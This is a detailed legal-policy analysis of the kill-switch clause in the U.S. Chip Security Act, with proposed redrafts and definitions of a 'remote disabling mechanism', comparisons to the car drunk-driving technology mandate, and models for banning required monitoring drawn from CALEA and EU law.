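Huizenga's *Chip Security Act*, as introduced in May 2025, contained no kill-switch clause. It defined a chip security mechanism in a single line and required the Secretary of Commerce to assess what further mechanisms chips might need, including ways to modify illicitly acquired chips, and then to mandate those the Secretary judged appropriate. Lieu, who later introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, was among the bill's original cosponsors, according to the *Action Alert* (2026) from FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill.

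The clause had appeared by July 15, 2025, in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement for the whole text that shows the old and new wording together. The clause was one of several concessions. The draft also moved the deadline for the first requirements from 180 days after enactment to one year, and it replaced the Secretary's duty to "develop requirements" for further mechanisms with incentives.

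Six weeks later, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), an attempt to attach the act to that year's defense bill, changed the verb. It was still a discussion draft, with a bracketed drafting question about which record the record-keeping provision meant. The June 2026 amendment, in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, went back to "direct".

| Version | Opening words of the clause | Cybersecurity | Location checks | Later enhancements |
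|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | No clause | No clause | No clause | The Secretary "shall" require those found appropriate |
| July 15, 2025 | "construed as directing the Secretary of Commerce to" | "undermine" | "hardware-based" | The Secretary "shall" require those found appropriate |
| August 29, 2025 | "construed as requiring the Secretary to" | "undermine" | "hardware-based" | The Secretary "shall" require any that the assessment identifies |
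| June 28, 2026 | "construed to direct the Secretary to" | "meaningfully undermine" | "requires physical changes to hardware" | The Secretary "may" require those found appropriate |

The switch between "direct" and "require" probably makes little difference, since both describe an obligation on the Secretary rather than a permission. The change from "shall" to "may" in the enhancement power matters more.

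Without the clause, the August 2025 version would have obliged the Secretary to require a kill switch within two years if the Secretary's assessment had identified one as a useful enhancement. In June 2026 there was no such obligation for the clause to remove. The clause still affects the act's primary requirement, which is that the Secretary must, within a year of enactment, require a mechanism that can verify whether a chip has gone astray. Because of the clause, nobody could argue that this duty made geofencing compulsory, even if the Secretary's own preliminary report recommended it.

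In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compares the original bill with the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved and notes that "shall" had already become "may". Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, wants stronger verification sooner and so objects to the change for the opposite reason to Nvidia's.

#### From committee to the defense bill

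The committee approved the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July, supporters were moving to add the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, along with two other measures on technology exports to China.

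House and Senate leaders later agreed to include all three. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on December 3, 2026, shortly before he opened the hearing with Nvidia's chief executive. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bills had undergone "minimal changes" and that the finished package could appear within days. Both chambers still had to pass it, although Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

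Congress had not published the final text by December 5, so the June wording is the best available guide to the clause. The phrase "minimal changes" offers only limited reassurance about the clause, because replacing "direct" with "authorize" would also be a minimal change.

### Reading the June 2026 wording

The clause applies to mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or "meaningfully undermine" its cybersecurity. The bill does not define a kill switch.

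The June text added the word "meaningfully." Any software that answers outside messages gives attackers something to probe, so under the 2025 wording an opponent could have argued that even a simple location check undermined a chip's security. The added word makes that argument much harder. But the clause doesn't say how much harm is meaningful, which could lead to disputes. Other parts of the June text help a little by requiring the Secretary, when considering enhancements, to analyze whether each method could introduce new vulnerabilities and to give priority to reducing cybersecurity risk.

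"May hinder" has no similar qualifier. Read literally, the phrase could cover a location check that occupied the chip for a few milliseconds a day. This is harmless in a rule of construction, particularly since the bill elsewhere lists location checks as an acceptable mechanism. But in a real prohibition, the same phrase would give a chipmaker grounds to challenge almost any technical requirement.

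In 2025, the second item in the list covered any "hardware-based" location mechanism, which might have included a check that relies on a secret key already built into the chip. The June version covers only a mechanism that requires physical changes to hardware. The act can therefore direct a firmware update that uses the existing key, but not a new location circuit. It is less clear whether it can direct a new circuit in a chip that is still being designed, since that would change the design but no existing hardware. The item also covers only location verification, so the special circuits for an expiring license, which stop a chip unless someone renews its permission, would have to come under the kill-switch item instead.

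Neither 2025 draft included the item on other enforcement authority. The item follows the same opening words as the rest of the list, so its literal meaning is that the act does not direct the Secretary to "limit any other enforcement authority" of the department or another federal agency, which hardly anyone would have thought it did. The drafters presumably meant that nothing in the act limits those powers, a common kind of provision, and a court would probably read it that way. The Commerce Department would then keep any power it already has under other export laws to demand a kill switch.

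### Whether the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches

The CAIS Action Fund, the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, has published a list of myths about the bill. The first myth is that the bill requires a backdoor, a kill switch or spyware. The Fund answers that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". It cites the clause as proof and describes it as stating that the bill may not be construed as requiring any mechanism that could hinder a chip.

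Both the myth and the answer to it are wrong. A statute does not forbid something merely by not requiring it, and this is true even of the clause as the Fund paraphrases it. The paraphrase also leaves out a step. Under the August 2025 version, which used the verb "requiring", nothing in the act could be construed as requiring the Secretary to require a kill switch. The clause therefore concerns only whether the act compels the Secretary to order a company to have one.

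The Fund's claim about backdoors and spyware has even less support, because neither word appears in the clause. The closest phrase, about undermining cybersecurity, is subject to the same limits as the rest of the clause.

Other supporters have read the clause in much the same way. FDD Action correctly called it a rule of construction but told members of Congress that it "ensures" that required mechanisms do not affect how a chip functions. Both groups may well be right about what the Commerce Department will do, since the act lists only audits, attestations and location checks, none of which can switch off a chip. But whether the department could do more depends on which power it uses.

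#### The enhancement power

Within two years of enactment, and then annually for three more years, the Secretary must assess whether the first set of mechanisms needs improvement. The Secretary may require an enhancement within two years of completing an assessment. If the act became law in December 2026 and the Secretary completed the last assessment at its deadline in December 2031, the Secretary could require an enhancement as late as December 2033, and the officials applying the clause by then could be people who had no part in writing it.

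The argument that the Secretary could choose a kill switch starts with the word "direct", because removing a duty to act leaves the permission to act in place. The assessment must cover any method that the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use", and disabling a stolen chip prevents its use. The Secretary may also require "additional mechanisms", so the power goes beyond making location checks more accurate.

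Another amendment to the same defense bill supports this reading. Representative John Moolenaar's proposal for an annual report on Chinese AI hardware, also before the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, includes a rule of construction that nothing in it may be read to "require or authorize" changes to export controls. A lawyer could argue that Congress knows how to withhold permission and did not do so in the chip clause. This is fairly weak evidence, because the two texts came from different members and neither was law.

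The opposing argument rests on the act's purpose. The act's mechanisms exist to verify whether someone has diverted a chip, and enhancements are supposed to "improve" those mechanisms, but a kill switch doesn't verify anything. The definition's catch-all covers other mechanisms only if they can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. But the word "including" comes before the whole list, so the definition might extend to mechanisms that the list doesn't describe.

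The drafting history also supports the narrower power. By July 2025 the drafters had removed the study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy regarded as effectively a kill switch. If the Secretary could require a kill switch anyway, the clause would have very little effect once "shall" had become "may". Courts generally try to avoid readings that leave a provision without effect, although the clause would still limit the duty that falls due in the first year.

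Congress also appears to have expected a small program. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which estimates the committee version's cost, mentions audits, attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. It allows for ten extra employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. An authority that had to keep renewing licenses for every exported AI chip would almost certainly need more staff. The estimate helps to show what legislators had in mind, but it can't take away a power that the text grants.

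On balance, the wording favors the Secretary, while the purpose and history favor a challenger. A cautious department would ask Congress for clearer authority before requiring a kill switch, but one under pressure after a major smuggling scandal might impose the requirement first and defend it later.

The agency might not have to defend its reading of the ban in court, because the June text extends the administrative procedures of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to the new provisions, including that law's exemption from ordinary court review. A company might still argue that the Secretary had acted entirely outside the law, but that case is harder to win. Courts now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means instead of deferring to the agency, but this helps a challenger only if a court will hear the case.

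#### Existing export law

The Commerce Department might not need the enhancement power. The 2018 law gives the president broad authority over exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, which the department exercises mainly by granting or refusing licenses. The Congressional Budget Office notes that exporters of advanced AI chips have no presumption of approval. An official who can refuse a license can usually also attach conditions to it.

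The department already attaches technical conditions to some licenses. In January 2026 it began considering exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. A qualified independent laboratory in the United States must first test the chips to confirm they do not exceed the permitted specifications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

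More exports now also need a license, and each license is an opportunity to impose a condition. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some buyers. It also requires a license for chips going to data centers anywhere in the world that sell large amounts of remote computing to Chinese companies, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight.

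A challenger could answer that a laboratory test is a poor precedent because it measures a chip as manufactured and ends before the sale, while a kill switch changes the chip and gives somebody power over it for years afterward. A court willing to hear the case might expect Congress to authorize such a step more plainly. The challenger could add that the Chip Security Act is the newer and more specific law, so the reluctance about kill switches that Congress showed in it should guide how the department uses its older powers.

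That last argument is weak. The chip clause begins with "Nothing in this section", which confines it to the act, and the item on other enforcement authority seems intended to keep it from affecting powers under other laws. If the 2018 law lets the department demand a kill switch, the clause almost certainly leaves that power intact. Beijing's regulator or a buyer in Singapore would therefore have little reason to treat the clause as a guarantee.

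### Redrafting the clause as a prohibition

The smallest useful change would be to borrow Moolenaar's verb, so that nothing in the act could be construed to "direct or authorize" the Secretary to require a kill switch. The enhancement power could then no longer plausibly be used to require one. The Secretary could still use the 2018 law to do so, because the sentence would still describe only what this act does.

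A recent dispute shows how officials can use one statute to do what another seems to forbid. A 2018 law bars the government from charging any fee "in connection with" an export license application. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China in exchange for a 25 percent payment. The administration then collected the money as a tariff under a 1962 trade law, charged when the chips entered the United States from Taiwan for a laboratory test required before they could go to China.

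The Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether the tariff breaks the ban on fees. The words "in connection with" arguably cover charges under other laws as well, but no court appears to have interpreted them. Someone drafting a ban on kill switches should expect officials to look for a similar route and close it explicitly. One possible version is:

> (1) Notwithstanding any other provision of law, no officer or employee of the United States may require a covered integrated circuit product to contain a remote disabling mechanism, whether by rule, by order or as a condition of a license or other authorization.
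>
> (2) Paragraph (1) does not limit any authority to require audits, attestations or location verification, or to deny, suspend or revoke a license.
>
> (3) Except as provided in paragraph (1), this section does not limit any other enforcement authority.

The opening phrase overrides the 2018 export law and any other statute. "No officer or employee" follows the 2011 internet bill and covers the Defense and Treasury Departments as well as Commerce. If the ban said only that officials may not "mandate" a kill switch, the government could argue that a condition on a license nobody is entitled to is not a mandate. The reference to license conditions prevents that argument, which the Congressional Budget Office has already made in another context. The office does not count new export licensing requirements, including those for chip security mechanisms, as mandates under the law on unfunded mandates,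 because nobody is entitled to an export license.

The second paragraph protects the safety objective by listing what regulators can still do. The third keeps the item on other enforcement authority but makes the ban an exception to it. Without that exception, the ban would conflict with the promise to preserve existing powers.

The redraft leaves out two phrases from the June text. "May hinder the capability or functionality" is too broad for an enforceable prohibition, for the reason given earlier. "Meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" is too vague for a prohibition and works better as an instruction to assess each proposed mechanism before requiring it. "Remote disabling mechanism" is a placeholder that needs a definition, which will determine whether it covers geofencing.

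| Possible action | June 2026 clause | With "or authorize" added | Redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Secretary requires a kill switch as an enhancement | Disputed | Forbidden in substance, since the act gives no authority | Forbidden |
| The Secretary makes one a condition of an export license under the 2018 law | The clause doesn't prevent it | The clause doesn't prevent it | Forbidden |
| Another department requires one under its own powers | The clause doesn't prevent it | The clause doesn't prevent it | Forbidden |
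| The Secretary requires a location check by firmware | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The Secretary offers faster licensing for chips with a kill switch | The clause doesn't prevent it | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, unless the incentive amounts to a requirement |
| A manufacturer adds a kill switch by choice | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Faster licensing is the most likely way around the redraft. The August 2025 version specifically mentioned expedited procedures for chips with approved improvements, and the June text still directs the Secretary to develop incentives. If a chip with a kill switch got its license in two weeks and a chip without one waited two years, few exporters would regard the switch as optional. Congress could borrow the phrase "have the effect of requiring" from the 1974 interlock act, or add "request" from the 2014 surveillance amendment. Either change would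 make the ban harder to avoid, but it would also make officials more nervous about discussing security features with exporters, including features the exporters had proposed themselves.

A more serious drawback of the redraft is that its opening phrase would also override emergency powers, even though the case for a ban is weakest when someone needs to stop a dangerous model on hardware that its developer doesn't control. Congress could limit the prohibition to requirements imposed "to prevent or detect illegal diversion", which would match the purpose of the Chip Security Act. But officials could then give a different reason for requiring the same kill switch, and a foreign buyer couldn't check which reason was the real one.

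A better solution is to keep the prohibition general and put any emergency exception in the text, naming the official who may invoke it and the kind of incident that justifies it. The exception would have to let officials require the mechanism before an emergency, since nobody can add circuits to chips that have already been sold. But then the chips would contain a kill switch, and the ban would only limit who may use it. Congress would have to choose between keeping the switch out of chips and having one available in an emergency, but the June clause leaves that choice to the Commerce Department.

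## Defining the banned mechanism

The redrafted prohibition would stop officials from requiring a "remote disabling mechanism", a term with no settled legal meaning. How far the ban reaches depends on how that term is defined. If it covers only a switch that waits for a shutdown command, officials can gain the same power by requiring an expiring license. But the ban could rule out the location checks the Chip Security Act relies on if the term covers anything that might slow a chip.

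### Name, function and control

A drafter can identify a mechanism by its common name, its effect on the machine, or who can trigger it.

A ban that identifies a mechanism by name is short and easy to explain to voters, but it works only if everyone uses the name for the same thing. The AI Kill Switch Act and the Chip Security Act, for example, use "kill switch" for different things. An official could also avoid such a ban by calling the device an authorization module.

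If the law defines a device by its function, an official can't get around the ban by renaming it. But a functional definition covers everything with that effect, including things nobody objects to. For example, modern processors slow themselves down when they overheat, which hinders their performance but prevents damage.

A definition based on control most closely matches the usual objection to kill switches, that they give an outsider power over somebody else's machine. It also requires the most decisions from the drafter, who has to settle whose control counts, whether the law protects the machine's owner or its user, and whether declining to renew a license is a form of control.

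The chip clause defines the banned mechanism with a functional phrase, "may hinder the capability or functionality", and gives two names, "kill switch" and "geofencing mechanism". In the June text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the words "such as" introduce the names, so they are examples and the functional phrase is the rule. The clause therefore covers an expiring license without mentioning it. If the drafters had written only "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", a lawyer could have argued that an expiring license was neither.

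Examples can still influence how a court reads the rule, because judges often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific items beside it. A court might decide that "hinder" means something about as serious as disabling a chip. That reading would be sensible, but a drafter can't rely on it. The examples may also be unclear. One geofence might shut down a chip that leaves the permitted area, while another only sends an alert. The clause mentions geofencing without distinguishing the two, even though an alert doesn't hinder the chip and is nearly the same as the location check that the bill accepts as a chip security mechanism.

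### The car "kill switch"

Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law required the Secretary of Transportation to mandate drunk-driving prevention technology in new passenger cars. Congress has spent several years arguing over whether this technology, which nobody has finished designing, is a kill switch. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, quotes the law's definition. The technology must monitor a driver's performance for signs of impairment, detect a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit, or do both. It must work "passively", which NHTSA interprets as without direct action by anyone in the car, and it must be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation".

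The mandate defines the technology by its function. According to ArcaMax, Congress named no particular technology so that carmakers and regulators would have flexibility. The candidates include sensors that sample the air in the car, fingertip readers, and cameras that watch the driver's eyes. A broad functional phrase gives the regulator many ways to comply with a mandate, but in a ban it would prohibit all of them.

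#### Why the two sides disagree about the name

Many opponents say the law would give the government control of people's cars. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, made that claim and compared the law to Orwell's *1984*, according to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. The Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (2026) describes a switch that lets the government disable vehicles remotely.

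Representative Thomas Massie, who has led the attempts to defund the law, makes a different objection, which applies even if no one outside the car is involved. If the car classifies someone's driving as bad, he told Congress, "it will disable itself", and the driver has no obvious way to appeal. Blaze Media's *Republicans speak out against 'kill switch' mandate for all new cars* (2026) reports that he also asked whether the police would have to help drivers stranded by mistake.

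Supporters of the law reject the label. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026), a campaign group, states that the law does not authorize remote shutdown, tracking or access to driving data. The head of the Distilled Spirits Council, a liquor trade group, told reporters, "There is no switch".

Supporters of the mandate are right that it doesn't call for remote control. Under section 24220, the car itself detects the problem and responds, so the device would be closer to a seat-belt interlock than to a kill switch. Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready*, which opposes the mandate, agrees that nobody is designing these systems to let outsiders disable cars.

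But MADD's assurance has the same limit as the chip clause, because a law can leave a remote connection unauthorized without forbidding it. According to Jalopnik's *Congress Votes Not To Repeal Mandatory Kill Switch*, Representative Scott Perry argues that once a car can shut itself down, letting the government do it remotely is no technological leap. He has a point about the engineering, especially for cars that already have an internet connection. Congress could address DeSantis's objection, though not Massie's, by adding a sentence that forbids any required system from accepting commands from outside the car.

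#### What NHTSA told Congress in February 2026

The law set a deadline of November 15, 2024, for a final rule and allowed an extension of up to three years. In its February report, NHTSA said it was committed to issuing the rule but gave no date. It had found no commercially available product that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. It also lacked an objective test for such a product, although it had built a prototype device that imitates the breath of a drunk person.

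Accuracy is the hardest problem because Americans make an estimated 227 billion car trips a year. NHTSA warned that even a system that was right 99.9 percent of the time could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes annually. It did not show its calculation, and simple multiplication gives a larger number:

227 billion trips × 0.1% = 227 million mistakes a year

Almost all of these mistakes would affect sober drivers, who make nearly all the trips. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If the system caught 99.9 percent of those, almost two-thirds of the drivers it stopped would still be sober. This assumes one test per trip and the same error rate for drunk and sober drivers, though a real system's error rates might differ. NHTSA knew of no technology claimed to be close to 99.9 percent accurate.

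The possible benefit is also large. Crashes involving a driver over the legal limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, about 30 percent of all traffic deaths, and MADD cites an estimate that the technology would eventually save more than 10,000 lives a year. NHTSA has not decided what a car should do if it detects impairment after setting off, since stopping in a traffic lane could be dangerous. According to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), an opinion piece against the mandate, the agency still had not issued regulations by late October.

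#### Attempts to repeal or defund the mandate

| Date | Proposal | Use of "kill switch" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 7, 2023 | Massie amendment to bar funds for section 24220 | Not in the official summary | The House rejected it, 201–229 (roll call 616) |
| February 2025 | H.R. 1137, a bill to repeal section 24220 | In the title | Not enacted |
| January 22, 2026 | Massie amendment to bar funds | In the official summary | The House rejected it, 164–268 (roll call 43) |
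| April and May 2026 | Amendments by Representatives Chip Roy and Eric Burlison to repeal section 24220 | None | Not enacted |
| June 3, 2026 | Amendment by Representative Michael Cloud and two colleagues to bar funds but allow a study | In the text, with a definition | A House committee adopted it, 33–26, but it is not law |

The summary in Bill Sponsor's *House Amendment 641 to House Bill 4820* (2023) simply describes the technology. The summary in the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026) describes the amendment as blocking funds for section 24220, "including any requirements enabling or supporting vehicle 'kill switch' technology". If the section requires no kill switch, the quoted phrase adds nothing, and the reference to section 24220 determines what the amendment does.

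Adding the label did not persuade the House. In 2023, 199 Republicans and 2 Democrats voted for the amendment and 19 Republicans voted against it, according to the Office of Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *Hageman Fights Law That Mandates Government-Controlled 'Kill Switch' In All Cars* (2023). In 2026, only 160 Republicans voted for it and 57 against, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Effort to Stop Kill Switch Technology in Vehicles Fails in U.S. House*. The comparison is imperfect because opponents of the device were already calling it a kill switch in 2023, and some members in 2026 may have wanted to protect the spending package.

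The repeal proposals avoid having to define the mechanism. The operative text of Burlison (2026) is one sentence stating that section 24220 "is repealed", and Roy (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, proposed almost the same sentence. The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Kill Switches in Cars Act* (2025) uses the label "kill switch" in its title but identifies the section by number. Perry was still campaigning for the bill in July 2026, according to McGreevy (2026) in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'* Citing the section is the most precise way to remove an existing mandate, but it can't prevent a new one. NHTSA could still try to require similar technology under its general power to set safety standards.

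The funding bar the committee adopted in June remains in the House's transportation spending bill. Senate appropriators released a rival version on November 16, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Push FAA to Accelerate Air Traffic Control Modernization*. The current stopgap funding runs out on December 11. The highway bill Burlison wanted to amend never reached the House floor and will probably have to wait for the new Congress, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*. Section 24220 is still law, and repeal looks less likely after January 3 because Democrats, almost all of whom opposed both of Massie's amendments, gained 47 House seats in November.

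#### The definition in the June funding bar

Section 425 of the spending bill before the U.S. Congress would bar the use of its funds to implement section 24220. The Secretary could still study ways to prevent drunk-driving deaths, but the study could not include four kinds of technology:

- "kill switch" technology that lets a federal, state or local agency, or its contractor, subcontractor or grantee, exercise "remote operation control" over a vehicle
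- in-vehicle technology that monitors or transmits operational, location, biometric or behavioral data
- technology that lets those same bodies remotely access a vehicle's data
- other "invasive or coercive" technology capable of violating a driver's privacy

The kill-switch item defines the banned mechanism by who controls it. It would not cover any of the devices that NHTSA has described, because they act inside the car. It would also miss a switch controlled by a carmaker, unless selling vehicles to an agency made the carmaker a government contractor, and such sales are a strange basis for deciding whether a company's technology is a kill switch.

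The item on monitoring defines the banned technology by function, and it would keep the Secretary from studying nearly any technology that checks whether a driver is drunk. A camera that watches the driver's eyes monitors biometric or behavioral data, and a breath sensor probably does too. The words "monitor or transmit" cover a sensor even if its readings never leave the car. Some research might continue under other powers, because NHTSA has been helping to develop alcohol sensors since 2008, long before section 24220 existed.

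Committee members could support the amendment without agreeing on what it would stop. *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision* (Sean Moran, Breitbart, 2026) reports that Cloud objected to surveillance of law-abiding drivers, while Representative Andy Harris objected to "the federal government controlling your car". The name "kill switch" covered both complaints. The amendment would have the same effect whichever description was right, so members had no reason to find out which was. A committee considering a ban on chip kill switches could avoid this by asking its members to vote on a written list of cases before they vote on the name.

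### Eight borderline cases

The following table does this for three simple bans. The ban by name forbids officials to require a "kill switch", without defining the term. The ban by function covers any mechanism that may hinder the capability or functionality of a chip or AI model. The ban by control covers any mechanism that lets someone other than the user disable a chip or model remotely. The second column assumes the bans are meant to keep outsiders from gaining power over hardware they don't own.

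| Case | Should the ban cover it? | By name | By function | By control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An authority sends a command that disables a chip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geofencing stops a chip outside permitted places | Yes | Probably not: too little | Yes | Unclear if the chip enforces a fixed boundary by itself |
| A chip stops when its license expires | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Probably, if refusing to renew counts as disabling |
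| An authority remotely throttles a chip, making it run slowly | Yes | Probably not: too little | Yes | No, if "disable" means a complete stop: too little |
| A chip stops until its owner installs a security update | No | No | Yes: too much | Probably: too much |
| A cloud company cuts off a customer | No | Unclear | Unclear, since the chips still work for others | Probably: too much |
| A developer stops a model it hosts | No | Probably: too much | Yes: too much | Yes: too much |
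| A location check slows a chip slightly | No | No | Yes: too much | No |

The functional ban catches everything it should, along with at least three things it shouldn't, which is why the redraft dropped the phrase.

The ban by control errs mainly because it protects the "user". That word includes cloud customers and people chatting with a hosted model, though it suits everyday explanations of a kill switch. Every cloud company must be able to cut off a customer who stops paying. Protecting the hardware's owner instead would remove most of these errors.

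### A definition for the redrafted ban

The following definition combines function with control and leaves out the name:

> (1) "Remote disabling mechanism" means hardware, firmware or software through which a person other than the owner of a covered integrated circuit product can stop the delivered product from working, or substantially reduce its performance, without the owner's agreement at that time. This applies whether the person sends a command, withholds a renewal, or sets a limit in advance on where, by whom or for what the product may be used.
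>
> (2) The term does not include a requirement to install an update that corrects a security vulnerability, if the update is available to every owner and the product returns to full operation once the owner installs it.

The second sentence of paragraph (1) covers the disable command, the expiring license, geofencing and a meter that halts a chip after a set amount of computation. It does not cover protection against overheating, because a temperature limit does not restrict who uses the chip, where or for what purpose.

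"Substantially reduce" covers throttling but not the small delay from a location check. A check that occupied a chip for 10 milliseconds every hour would take up about 0.0003 percent of its time. Congress could avoid arguments about "substantially" by replacing it with a figure, such as 5 percent of performance over a day. "Delivered product" excludes chips that are slower by design, such as Nvidia's H20, because nobody reduces their performance after the sale.

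Cloud cutoffs fall outside the definition because the provider usually owns the chips, which keep working. A developer stopping its own model also falls outside it, because this ends a program and leaves the chip free to run another. The AI Kill Switch Act could therefore pass without conflicting with this ban.

The phrase "at that time" prevents the Commerce Department from requiring every buyer to accept remote shutdown in the sales contract and then arguing that the owner had agreed. The department could still require an anti-theft lock that only the owner controls. Such a lock would help a data center whose chips were stolen, but it would not stop owners who smuggle their own chips.

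The main remaining weakness concerns automatic updates. A manufacturer that can install new firmware without the owner's help could add a kill switch to a chip that was sold without one. Read literally, paragraph (1) might therefore cover the update system itself as a remote disabling mechanism, which would prevent officials from requiring automatic security patches. If Congress added an exception for automatic updates, officials could require a system that could later be used to install a kill switch, much as Perry fears for cars.

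An exception would probably do less harm, because unpatched chips are a danger now and the ban would still forbid officials from ordering the manufacturer to install a kill switch. But the ban would not restrain a foreign government with influence over the manufacturer, or a thief who stole the key the manufacturer uses to sign updates. Letting owners inspect and delay each update would give them some protection but leave known security holes open for longer.

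## Drafting bans on required monitoring

Monitoring works continuously, and most of the people it examines have done nothing wrong. It reduces their privacy from the first day, even if no key is stolen and no official makes a mistake, whereas a kill switch has no effect until somebody uses it. Monitoring can also reveal a threat before anyone is hurt. A drafter can't just replace "remote disabling mechanism" with "monitoring" in the redrafted chip clause, because a ban on all required monitoring would also stop a court from ordering a company to check one suspect's account.

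Two established laws offer models. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone companies to be able to intercept a particular customer's calls, but does not let the police dictate how they do it. Since 2000, European Union law has barred governments from requiring internet companies to monitor all their users, but governments can still order a search for something specific.

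### The American wiretap law of 1994

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs* (2011), sets a performance standard for carriers in section 1002(a). A carrier's equipment must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and deliver them to the government under a court order or other lawful authorization, "to the exclusion of any other communications". The carrier must also protect the privacy of communications that the authorization doesn't cover. Every carrier must therefore build the capability but may use it only against particular people.

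Section 1002(b) then limits the duty in three ways.

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) "does not authorize any law enforcement agency or officer" to require "any specific design" of equipment, services or system configurations, or to prohibit a company from adopting any equipment, service or feature. The police therefore can't use the act to block a new product on the grounds that it would be hard to tap. This limit is stronger than the chip clause, which removes only a duty to act. But it restricts only powers under CALEA, and only those of law enforcement. Section 1006 still lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set technical standards if the industry fails to.

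The interception duty does not apply to information services, which are services for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming" or otherwise handling information via telecommunications. The definition includes electronic messaging, and a chatbot fits it closely. However, the FCC may treat a service as a carrier if it replaces a substantial part of local telephone service. In 2005 the FCC used that power to extend the duty to broadband companies and many internet telephone services.

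A carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's communications, or ensure that the government can, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. A carrier may therefore offer encryption that it has no key to. This limit would protect chatbot users much less, because a company that hosts a model ordinarily has to process users' words in readable form to answer them.

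Two later sections are also worth copying. Under section 1004, nobody may activate an interception inside a carrier's switching premises without lawful authorization and the deliberate involvement of a carrier employee. Section 1006 treats a carrier as compliant if it follows a publicly available industry standard, and lets it launch a service even if no standard exists.

CALEA keeps the police from designing the wiretapping capability, but the capability is still a security risk, as the flawed telephone switches described by Abelson and colleagues show. Legislators who object to the capability itself need a different model.

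### The European ban on general monitoring

Article 15 of the 2000 e-Commerce Directive, available on EUR-Lex, protects companies that transmit, temporarily copy or host other people's information. Its first paragraph forbids member states to impose two things on them:

- a general obligation to monitor the information they transmit or store
- a general obligation "actively to seek facts or circumstances indicating illegal activity"

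The second item stops a government from getting around the first by telling a company to look for crime without telling it to monitor. Under the article's second paragraph, member states may still require companies to report alleged illegal activity promptly to the authorities and to identify, on request, customers whose information they store.

The ban is now in Article 8 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services. The text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring*, keeps both prohibitions but no longer addresses them only to member states, so an EU body can't impose such a duty under the DSA either. A later EU law of equal rank could still create an exception. Recital 30, which explains the article and is reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Recitals DSA 30*, extends the idea to duties that amount to general monitoring "de facto".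 It still allows monitoring "in a specific case", including when national authorities order it.

The ban also leaves reporting duties in place. Under Article 18, a hosting company must tell the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but it doesn't have to search for such information.

### Where the court drew the line

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered how specific an order must be in *Scarlet v SABAM* (2011). A Belgian music-rights society wanted an internet provider to block illegal file sharing. The filter would have examined every customer's electronic communications passing through the provider's service, preventively, indefinitely and at the provider's sole expense. The court held that EU law precluded the order because it would have required general monitoring. SCL's *Filtering by ISPs* explains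 that the order also failed to strike a fair balance between copyright on one side and, on the other, the provider's freedom to do business, customers' data protection and the freedom to receive information. The court was also concerned that the filter might block lawful communications.

The CJEU reached the opposite result in *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019). An Austrian politician had won a ruling that a Facebook post about her was defamatory, and she wanted copies removed as well. The court allowed an order covering identical posts by any user, and posts with essentially the same meaning if Facebook did not have to assess for itself whether they were illegal. The directive's recitals permit monitoring obligations in a specific case, and this order qualified because a court had already found the statement unlawful.

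In *Poland v Parliament* (2022), Poland challenged Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which makes large sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless, among other things, they make their best efforts to block works that rightsholders have identified. Poland argued that this forced platforms to filter uploads in advance and so violated freedom of expression. The court agreed that platforms would often need automatic filters and that these restricted expression, but it upheld the article because of its safeguards. Filters must distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful material, rightsholders must supply the necessary information, and users must be able to complain. Platforms also need not block material if they would have to make an independent assessment to establish that it was unlawful.

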